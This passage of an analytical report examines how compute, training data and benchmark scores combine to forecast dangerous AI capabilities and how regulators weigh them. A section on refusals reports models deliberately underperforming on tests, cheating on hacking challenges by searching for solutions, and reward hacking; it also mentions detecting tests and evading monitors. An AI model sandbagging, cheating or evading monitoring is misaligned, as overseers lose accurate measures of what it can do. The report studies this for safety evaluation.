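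Suppose the correct weights are 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for the score, and that both predictors and the unexplained variation have a standard deviation of 1. With 50 models and no correlation between the predictors, the standard error of each weight is 0.14. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.32, so the estimated weight on compute could easily fall between −0.4 and 0.8. A forecaster might therefore conclude from one sample that compute lowers the danger and from another that it matters as much as the score.

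The forecasts can still be good. When the estimated weight on compute is too high, the weight on the score is usually too low, and their sum has a standard error of only 0.15. The two errors therefore mostly cancel for a model one standard deviation above average on both. They don't cancel for a model with a high score and average compute, and the standard error of its forecast is again 0.32. The forecast is least certain for efficient models like this one, where the choice of weights matters most.

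For this reason, a better test of compute is whether adding it reduces the error on models outside the data. A weight that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that compute is useless, and the weight's size is a poor guide to what compute contributes.

### Related models

Models in one family share data, methods and often mistakes, so a forecast that is too high for one is likely to be too high for the others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found this pattern among models from the same developer. Claude models tended to do better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted and worse on an image benchmark, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

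Suppose a data set has 40 models in eight families of five, and the forecast errors of any two models in the same family have a correlation of 0.6. For estimating a method's average error, the 40 models provide only as much information as about 12 independent ones, because 40/(1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 11.8. In Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, 27 of the 38 models were official versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma or Phi-3.

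A random split makes the problem worse because it puts some members of a family in the fitting data and others in the test data. Suppose families differ from the overall trend with a standard deviation of 8 points, and models differ from their family with a standard deviation of 4. A method fitted to several members of a family can predict another member with an error of little more than 4 points, but its error for a model from a new family would be about 9.

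Some inputs then look useful only because they identify a model's family. If every Llama 2 model has the same share of code in its training data, a flexible method can use that share to identify the family and predict its other members' scores. This would reduce the error on a random split without helping to predict a new family. Liu and colleagues divided their 92 models into three parts and tested on each in turn, so this could account for some of their gain.

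Repeating the split doesn't create new evidence either. Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison with 50 random seeds and found very small p-values, one below 10⁻²¹. These p-values show that the gain is consistent across different divisions of the same 92 models, but not how much it would vary with a different set of models.

### How to test an added input

A test of whether compute, or any other input, improves a forecast from scores has five steps.

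1. Fix the question before looking at the results. Choose the target, the date on which the forecast would be made and the measure of error, and use only information that would be available on that date.
2. Fit the forecast with and without the input. Use the same models and the same type of formula both times, and leave out of both versions any model whose compute is unknown.
3. Hold out whole families, then repeat the test by holding out all models released after a certain date. Calculate any capability measure without the held-out results for the target.
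4. Compare the errors of the two versions on each held-out model, average the differences within each family, and calculate an interval that treats families as the independent cases.
5. Repeat the test with better measures of capability, such as an index of many benchmarks instead of a single score.

In the third step, holding out families tests whether the forecast works for an unfamiliar developer or training recipe. Holding out later releases tests whether it still works after changes in how everyone trains models.

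An invented example shows why the fourth step treats each model family as one case. There are six families of five models each, and the table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Held-out family | Scores only | Scores and compute | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 8.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| D | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| E | 7.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
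| F | 6.0 | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.3 | −0.7 |

Adding compute reduces the average error by 11%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −2.0 to +0.7, so it may not help at all. Most of the gain comes from family C, and the average change without that family is −0.2. If the error changed by the same amount for all five models in each family, counting the 30 models as independent cases would narrow the interval to between −1.1 and −0.2, making the gain look well established without any new evidence.

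*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* comes close to this procedure in its test of transcripts, counting each of the 16 new models as one case. Forecasts from transcripts gave more probability to the models' true ability than forecasts from scores did (p = 0.005).

The fifth step helps explain a gain, because a benefit that comes only from correcting noise in the scores should shrink as the capability measure improves. The choice of measure can make a large difference. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 18 benchmarks, each used alone to predict time horizons, had a median R² of 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the index. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than guessing the average. Almost any sensible input could improve a forecast that poor.

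### Which studies have run this test

| Study | What it compared | What it held out | Did it add an input to scores? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruan and colleagues | Compute or scores | Stronger and later models | No |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Six routes from compute or date | Later releases | No |
| *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* | Compute or a constant limit | Later releases | No |
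| Schaeffer and colleagues | Compute, parameters and tokens, or solution probabilities | The largest model | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Size and tokens, with or without design features | A third of the models at a time | No |
| Kearns | Scores and size in one type of model, scores alone in another | The strongest 20% of models | Yes, but the type of model also changed |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Scores, with or without facts about models and tasks | Individual scores | Yes, but not size on its own |
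| Zhu | Scores, with or without facts about the model | Whole models | Yes, but size was often missing |

Zhu's comparison comes closest to the full test, and it showed no benefit from the added facts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found a benefit, but their method already used other scores from the models it was predicting.

Researchers could run a small version of the test with public data. Pimpale and colleagues list parameters, training tokens, release dates, Elo ratings and six benchmark scores for all 38 models they studied. Researchers could use these data to predict each benchmark score from Elo, with and without compute, holding out one developer at a time. But the models come from only about a dozen organisations, so the test could detect a benefit from adding compute only if it were large. Even fewer results are available for dangerous capabilities.

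## Do these findings carry over to dangerous capabilities?

Most of the studies above predicted scores on ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics or general knowledge. Forecasts of skilled help with cyberattacks or biological weapons are different because developers can add or remove the training data that matters most for the harm, and testers decide how long a model may work on each task. Testers also evaluate only a few models, most of them strong.

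Biology evaluations also do not measure biological risk directly. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation concerned with nuclear and biological threats, they may examine a model, a complete system, its safeguards or how AI access changes what people can do. One of the most common is the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions, according to Epoch AI, are about solving problems in complex laboratory procedures. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. However, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a new language model, explains that the test measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

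### Training data as a direct path

An experiment shows that the simple causal diagram, which had no direct arrow from inputs to the dangerous capability, needs one from training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens. Each model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rule, and only the content of the training data differed between them.

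The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents about biology that could have dangerous uses. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two of about 6,200 specialist terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents for the final phase and kept the harmless ones. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

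They then gave the models the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25% on average. Its questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need.

| Training data | All questions | Questions without shortcuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |
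| Milder filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |

The last column leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On both sets, filtering removed 42% to 51% of the score above chance. It had no noticeable effect on tests of common sense, text comprehension or the parts of MMLU unrelated to biology. A forecaster who knew only these models' compute, parameters, token counts and general scores would have given them all the same forecast and missed a gap of about 12 points.

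The filtered models might have done worse because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions. Both improved by about 2 points on the questions without shortcuts, so the gap remained.

Filtering could have a smaller effect elsewhere. The researchers drew their list of terms from papers collected for the same benchmark, so the filter matched the test unusually well. The models were also much weaker than the leading ones. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool might be almost as useful to an attacker as an unfiltered one.

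Developers can also use training data to strengthen a particular capability. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model specialised in cybersecurity. It was competitive with much larger models on six security benchmarks and kept its general abilities. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data as the filtering experiment does, and answering questions about security is not the same as breaking into a network. But the result is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that a highly specialised model can score low on Epoch's general index and still be very capable in its own field.

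Knowing about the training data can help even after a direct test of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering the training data with circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text. Both methods lowered the hazard score. When the researchers further trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the protection from circuit breaking quickly failed, while the filtered models' scores did not rise. The filtered models also resisted training on 300 million tokens of hazard-related biology much better. Two open-weight models with the same low score can therefore pose different risks, because one never learned the material and the other can easily recover it.

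### How closely dangerous-capability tests follow general ability

If a hazard test ranks models in the same order as ordinary benchmarks, the earlier findings should largely apply to it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared such rankings for 26 chat models. They used the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks as each model's general score and compared the resulting ranking with results on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. They also compared WMDP results with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate. Their correlations are negative because they counted hazardous knowledge as a lack of safety. The table reverses the sign.

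| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general score | Correlation with compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Updating fully on both compute and the general score would have counted most of the evidence twice. But the table suggests that compute could still add some information. Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.965 between compute and the general score for base models. If the correlation for chat models was between 0.9 and 0.965, adding compute to a regression on the general score would have reduced the unexplained variance in the biology ranking by about 30%, and in the cybersecurity ranking by 4% to 14%.

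This calculation is rough because the two columns cover slightly different sets of models, and because it measures fit to known results rather than error on new ones. Even a real gain might only reflect noise in the general score.

As in Ruan and colleagues' sample, the correlations are high partly because the models differed so much. The weakest had half a billion parameters, and the strongest was among the best open models of the time. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of ordinary benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of models raises such correlations.

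Small samples can mislead even more. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found a correlation of 0.85 between one safety measure and MMLU among the first nine models, but only 0.16 with 20 models. These tests measure safe behaviour rather than dangerous skill, but many studies of dangerous capabilities include equally few models.

For cyberattacks, the best available comparison is between Epoch AI's cyber index and its general index. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the cyber index draws on 34 security benchmarks beyond those in the general index. A model that scores higher on the cyber index than on the general one is better at security tasks than its other results would suggest. However, Epoch AI scales the cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the two would rise together even if cyber skill were advancing twice as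 fast as general ability. The gap between them can therefore show an unusual model or a sudden jump, but not a long-term difference in progress.

An earlier version of the cyber index did show a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. These estimates compare each model with the trend over time, so they don't show whether Mythos Preview's cyber skill rose more than its general ability or both jumped together.

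The article also shows that skill at cyberattacks involves more than one ability. Most of the benchmarks in the index test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. There is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at *finding* flaws. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's programme for securing important software had also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In curl, a heavily checked software library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A predictor that works for exploiting flaws may work less well for finding them.

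SecureBio, which develops biosecurity tests, publishes a Bio Capabilities Index calculated by the same method as Epoch AI's general index. Researchers could use the two indices to measure how closely biology skill follows general ability, though the leading models may be hard to tell apart. On one biology test in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other. The report's version of the virology test has only 107 questions because it leaves out the 172 that need images, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

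### Compute used while answering

A score also depends on the token budget the tester sets, which limits how much text the model can read and write in one attempt, including its reasoning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks with very large token budgets. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute.

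On ordinary benchmarks, the benefit of going beyond the usual budget varied widely.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
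| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

For cyberattacks, the study used 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Ten models had up to 50 million tokens for each attempt. To judge whether a model was still improving at that limit, the researchers compared its score at the full budget with its score at half:

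growth at the limit = [score(full) − score(half)] / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from doubling the budget by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3, gives the gain from a tenfold increase. For example, 1 point per doubling is about 3.3 points per tenfold increase. The researchers treated growth below 1 point as nearly flat, and all ten models were above that, so even 50 million tokens was too few to show how well these models could do.

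Their second cyber test was a 32-step simulated network attack like the one Kimi K3 attempted, with a limit of 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were still improving at the limit. The other two had stopped improving, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and Mythos Preview at a high one. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model is too weak to use more tokens or that it has little left to gain.

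A small token budget can also hide progress. On the capture-the-flag challenges, newer models solved more of the hard tasks and solved them more reliably, and across the study their advantage tended to show at large budgets. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of cyber task leading models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. The institute used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth of the budget in the capture-the-flag study, so the trend might be different with a larger limit.

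The compute a model uses while answering is a test condition. Training compute is fixed once training ends, but a tester can run the same model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens or 50 million. In the causal diagram, this budget has an arrow to the score but none to the model's latent capability. An attacker also chooses a budget, so a forecast should state how many tokens it assumes the attacker can afford.

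Ignoring the number of tokens used in testing can make training compute look more useful than it is. Suppose two models are equally able, but the second was trained with ten times the compute. If the second model's wealthier developer also tests it with ten times as many tokens, raising its score by 8 points, a regression will attribute those 8 points to training compute. The gap disappears when both models are tested with the same token budget. Recording that budget corrects the measurement, so it doesn't count any evidence twice.

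The cyber results are also limited because the models came from only two developers and the testers told each model whether it had solved the task. An attacker often gets similar feedback, because a break-in either works or fails, but some steps in a real attack don't clearly show whether they worked.

### What happens when only strong models are tested

Evaluators have good reasons to concentrate on strong models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, focuses on frontier models because companies are most likely to use them where the stakes are high. But leaving out weak models can hide the effect of compute, as an earlier example showed, and can even make the effect appear reversed.

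Suppose compute C and the quality of the training recipe R can each be 1, 2 or 3, and that there is one model for each of the nine combinations. As in the earlier recipe example, R raises general ability and also adds attack skill directly:

general ability = C + R

attack skill = general ability + 2R

Evaluators test only the six models with a general ability of 4 or more. The table gives the average for each level of compute.

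| Compute | General ability, all nine models | General ability, tested models | Attack skill, all nine models | Attack skill, tested models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

Among all nine models, each extra unit of compute goes with one more unit of general ability and one more of attack skill. Among the tested models, the link with general ability is only half as strong, and the correlation between compute and attack skill falls from 0.32 to −0.19. This happens because a low-compute model gets tested only if it has an excellent recipe, which also makes it a good attacker.

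A forecaster who fitted a line to compute and attack skill among the tested models would therefore expect less danger from a model with more compute. But a regression that also includes general ability gives the same formula in both groups:

attack skill = 3 × general ability − 2 × compute

The selection does not bias the estimates here because evaluators chose the models by a variable already in the regression. Forecasts that use scores are therefore less vulnerable to selection bias than forecasts from compute alone. If evaluators chose models for another reason, such as private signs of unusual attack skill, even the joint regression could be biased.

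### Refusals, deliberate underperformance and cheating

A model may score low on dangerous tasks because it refuses some of them. Suppose one model can solve 80% of the tasks but refuses half of them at random, while another can solve 40% and never refuses. Both score 40%. If someone with access to the first model's parameters trains away the refusals, its score rises to 80%.

Refusals don't follow general ability the way hazardous knowledge does. Ren and colleagues found correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 between the general ability of the chat models they studied and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured hazardous knowledge and resistance to persuasion separately in 12 commercial models. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose within every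 model family, but resistance showed no common trend.

If refusals are unrelated to compute, they act like noise in the score. Compute then deserves more weight in an estimate of what the model could do, by the earlier argument about noisy tests. But testers can usually learn more by removing the noise, either by counting refusals separately or by using questions that models rarely refuse. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses WMDP for this reason, and measures compliance separately with a set of openly dangerous requests. Testers can also train an open-weight model to comply. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, acknowledges that a fuller test of attack skill would include this kind of malicious fine-tuning.

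A model might also recognise a test and perform badly on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart think training a model on examples of the task could bring out its real ability for known types of software flaw, where people can supply examples, but not for skills beyond human ability. A hazard score far below a model's general score is a reason to look for deliberate underperformance. Filtered training data or refusals could produce the same gap, so the developer's records of the training data would help to explain it.

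Scores can also be too high. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges from Cybench. When models had no instructions against cheating, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, such as searching the web for a solution, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Cheating inflated some scores up to fivefold. Strict instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% without reducing the share of challenges that models solved honestly. A forecaster who compares results from testers with different rules may mistake a difference in cheating for a difference in skill.

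### The case for each input

None of these studies used held-out new models to test whether adding compute, parameter count or training data to benchmark scores improves forecasts of dangerous capabilities. The ranking below is therefore based on causal evidence and on what the scores are likely to miss.

The case for a separate weight is weakest for *parameters*. The compute estimate already includes the parameter count, and the small security model shows that specialised data can make up for a large difference in size. A forecaster who knows the compute and the scores has little reason to add the parameter count, unless tests on new models show that it improves the forecast.

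There is a moderate case for including training compute in forecasts of dangerous capabilities. It is often known before anyone has tested a model, and it correlated closely with hazardous knowledge across the wide range of models in 2024. It can also help when refusals or small tests make the hazard score unreliable. But the evidence doesn't show that compute raises dangerous capability except by raising general ability, and compute varies less among the leading models that evaluators mostly test. Compute should get little weight once there are good test results for a model on tasks close to the feared harm.

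*Training data* has the strongest case for being added to benchmark scores, provided the forecaster knows what the data contains. In the filtering experiment, the content of the data accounted for a difference in hazardous knowledge that token counts and general scores did not reflect, and it showed which models would be hard to retrain for harmful use. A forecaster who has only general scores should lower the estimate of a model's biological knowledge if the developer removed hazardous biology from the data. If a direct test already shows low knowledge, lowering the estimate again would count the filtering twice, though the forecaster can still use the fact that the data was filtered to judge what further training might restore.

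Forecasters can rarely get this information. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filtering worked.

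## Do legal thresholds and risk scorecards count the same evidence twice?

Regulators have the same inputs and benchmark scores as forecasters, but they must use them to make a decision about each model. Whether they count evidence twice depends on their rule for combining it. The EU AI Act is the main example because it lists compute, other inputs and benchmark results together.

### What the EU AI Act asks the Commission to weigh

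The Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the developers of models "with systemic risk". According to *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a copy of the law from the compliance company Prighter, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators can judge with tools including benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

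On the first route, a model is presumed under Article 51(2) to have high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, and can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class. The page shows the law as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments, so they left the compute threshold in place.

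A presumption determines who has to produce evidence but adds none itself. The Commission could still count evidence twice at the next step, when it judges the developer's arguments. Suppose a developer submits low scores on good tests, and the Commission replies that the model used a lot of compute. That reply would count the compute again, because the compute had already created the presumption. A sounder reply would explain why the tests might have missed some of the model's capabilities.

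The Commission's own route leaves more room for error. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists what the Commission "shall take into account": the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, types of input and output, benchmarks and other evaluations, and the number of users. The annex doesn't assign weights to these criteria, and the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for "an overall assessment of the criteria".

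Under this wording, officials don't have to add up the criteria, but they get no warning against doing so, even though the inputs on the list overlap with one another and with the benchmark results. The annex also lets officials infer compute from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training. An official who treated high energy use as a further reason for concern would be counting compute again.

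The overlap may do the most harm when it makes a model look safe. The law already presumes that models above 10²⁵ FLOP belong in the class, so the Commission needs its own route mainly for models below that level. An official who marks down an efficient model for having few parameters, and again for its low compute, could dismiss the kind of model this route can catch. The Commission could correct this without new legislation, because *Article 52*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets it specify and update the annex's criteria.

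### One model under three rules

Suppose an authority uses five criteria to decide whether to restrict access to a model because of its hacking skill. The cut-offs below are invented, but the figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are the real ones given at the start. The last column describes an imaginary model with the same training tokens and scores but only 13 billion active parameters.

| Criterion | Cut-off | V4-Pro | Smaller model |
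| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 40 billion | 49 billion (met) | 13 billion (not met) |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 33 trillion (met) | 33 trillion (met) |
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁴ (met) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ (not met) |
| Graduate-level science questions | 85% | 90% (met) | 90% (met) |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 50% | 32% (not met) | 32% (not met) |
| Criteria met | | 4 | 2 |

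If the authority adds up the points and restricts models with four, it restricts V4-Pro but not the smaller model, although the two did equally well on every test. The models differ only in active parameters, but the smaller one gets two fewer points because having fewer active parameters also lowers its compute.

If the authority instead acts when any criterion is met, it restricts both models. Repeated evidence does no harm here, because meeting a second criterion changes nothing. But the authority would restrict the smaller model even if the only criterion it met was training on a large amount of text.

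If the authority uses compute only to choose which models to test, a model above the cut-off has to take a hacking test, and the result decides what happens next. V4-Pro takes the test, scores 32% and stays unrestricted. The smaller model is never tested. If the cut-off were the EU's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, V4-Pro would fall just below it and also go untested, unless the training that the estimate leaves out raised its total above the cut-off.

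The 1,000 invented models used earlier can show how often each rule goes wrong, which a single model can't. Of these, 200 have the dangerous capability, and compute adds no information about it once the score is known. Suppose the authority wants to restrict every model with at least a 50% chance of having the capability.

| Rule | Models tested | Models restricted | Capable models caught | False alarms |
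| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the score alone | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Add the separate evidence from score and compute | 1,000 | 240 | 144 | 96 |
| Restrict for a high score or high compute | 655 | 405 | 183 | 222 |
| Test only high-compute models, then use the score | 345 | 240 | 144 | 96 |

By adding the evidence, the authority estimates only a 35% chance that a model with a high score and low compute has the capability. It therefore does not restrict any of the 60 such models, although 36 of them have the capability. It restricts the same models as an authority that tests only those with high compute, but runs almost three times as many tests.

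Restricting models based on either compute or score catches three additional capable models compared with using the score alone, but adds 102 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing a capable model is at least 34 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. Someone worried about biological weapons might accept that ratio. The rule would also work better if the scores were noisy, because compute would then help identify some of the capable models that the test missed.

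Testing only high-compute models keeps testing costs low, but it can miss capable models that are small and efficient. An authority could catch more of them by lowering the compute cut-off or testing a random sample of the models below it. It would also need tests that developers haven't trained for, because training for a test can inflate the scores the authority relies on.

Compute is useful for choosing which developers to test because a developer knows it before training starts. Authorities can also use it to plan. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected total spending on compute, divided it among models of different sizes, and forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval). Forecasting how many models will do well on a virology test is much harder.

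### Assigning the highest tier on any axis

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* applies the any-criterion rule to the question of who may use a system. It rates each system from Tier 1 (open to all) to Tier 3 (vetted organisations only) on four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combination of intended use and demonstrated safety. The system's tier is the highest of the four:

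T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A tutoring system might get Tier 1 for its use and its field, Tier 2 for capability, and Tier 3 for autonomy because it works for long periods without supervision. The formula puts it in Tier 3. Capability and autonomy overlap, since more capable systems can usually work alone for longer, but a second rating of 3 would not raise the result.

The drawback is again false alarms. If each of four axes independently had a 10% chance of being rated too high, at least one would be rated too high 34% of the time. Shared errors would lower that figure.

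The proposal treats compute as "a floor, not a ceiling", so low compute never lowers an efficient model's tier. But the floor can conflict with the leading role that the proposal gives dangerous-capability tests at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3. If a model's compute put it in Tier 3 and thorough tests found nothing dangerous, the floor would keep it there. The proposal doesn't set a compute figure for each tier, so it is hard to tell how often this would happen.

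One provision could bring double counting back. A system that has not passed its dangerous-capability tests may move up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. The same tests already help determine its capability rating, so one bad result could raise the system from Tier 1 to Tier 2 for capability and then to Tier 3 for safety. Regulators could avoid this by letting the result affect only the safety rating inside the formula, without adding a tier afterwards.

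### Should limits use perplexity instead?

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about pre-training loss, a measure that lies between compute and benchmark scores. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

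Loss depends partly on compute and is partly an indicator of later benchmark scores. It also improves when a developer finds better data or algorithms, which compute doesn't measure. Loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, while most benchmark scores describe it afterward.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. These limits would rest on "perplexity and other measurements" rather than perplexity alone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

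The case for using loss rather than compute got stronger two weeks later. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on Anthropic's reply by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. California and New York use that figure in their laws on frontier models. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering such thresholds to 10²⁵ FLOP.

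Loss also doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark, and it can give an early warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that this figure fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster pace, OpenAI would get from 0.732, the figure for its unreleased November model, to that range in two and a half to four months.

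Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own, and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. The table combines OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, as reported by 机器之心.

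| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse. For example, changing the final stage of pre-training can raise the loss without harming the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its capability index, however, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about its results.

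The last objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's automated audits found slightly less misaligned behaviour in its larger models. Scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. OpenAI's side also has evidence, since models can do more without writing out their reasoning as loss falls, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models used as monitors to improve too.

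In an independent analysis, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted a regression to 19 open-weight reasoning models, predicting Epoch AI's index from both perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. If the result carries over to closed models, limiting loss by capping perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. The cap could slow progress by less than that, because developers would put more effort into the later stages of training.

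Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. The reported losses of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore can't be compared directly. Ivanov adjusted for this difference and got much the same result on web text, code and other data, so a shared measure still looks feasible if developers agree on the test text.

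Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after reinforcement learning, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A regulator who gave points for each would count a good pre-training run several times. It seems better to give most of the weight to the newest measure available, moving from compute before training to loss after pre-training and then to the index after reinforcement learning. A forecaster who knew only o3's loss would have expected it to be about as capable as GPT-4o. Once o3 scored 22 points higher on the index, its loss was no longer a reason to lower the estimate.

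Loss may still be evidence of how capable a model could become. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower index score, perhaps because it had received less reinforcement learning. If so, its base model had room to improve that the index did not measure, and a regulator deciding how closely to watch its later training would have had a reason to look at both its loss and its index score.
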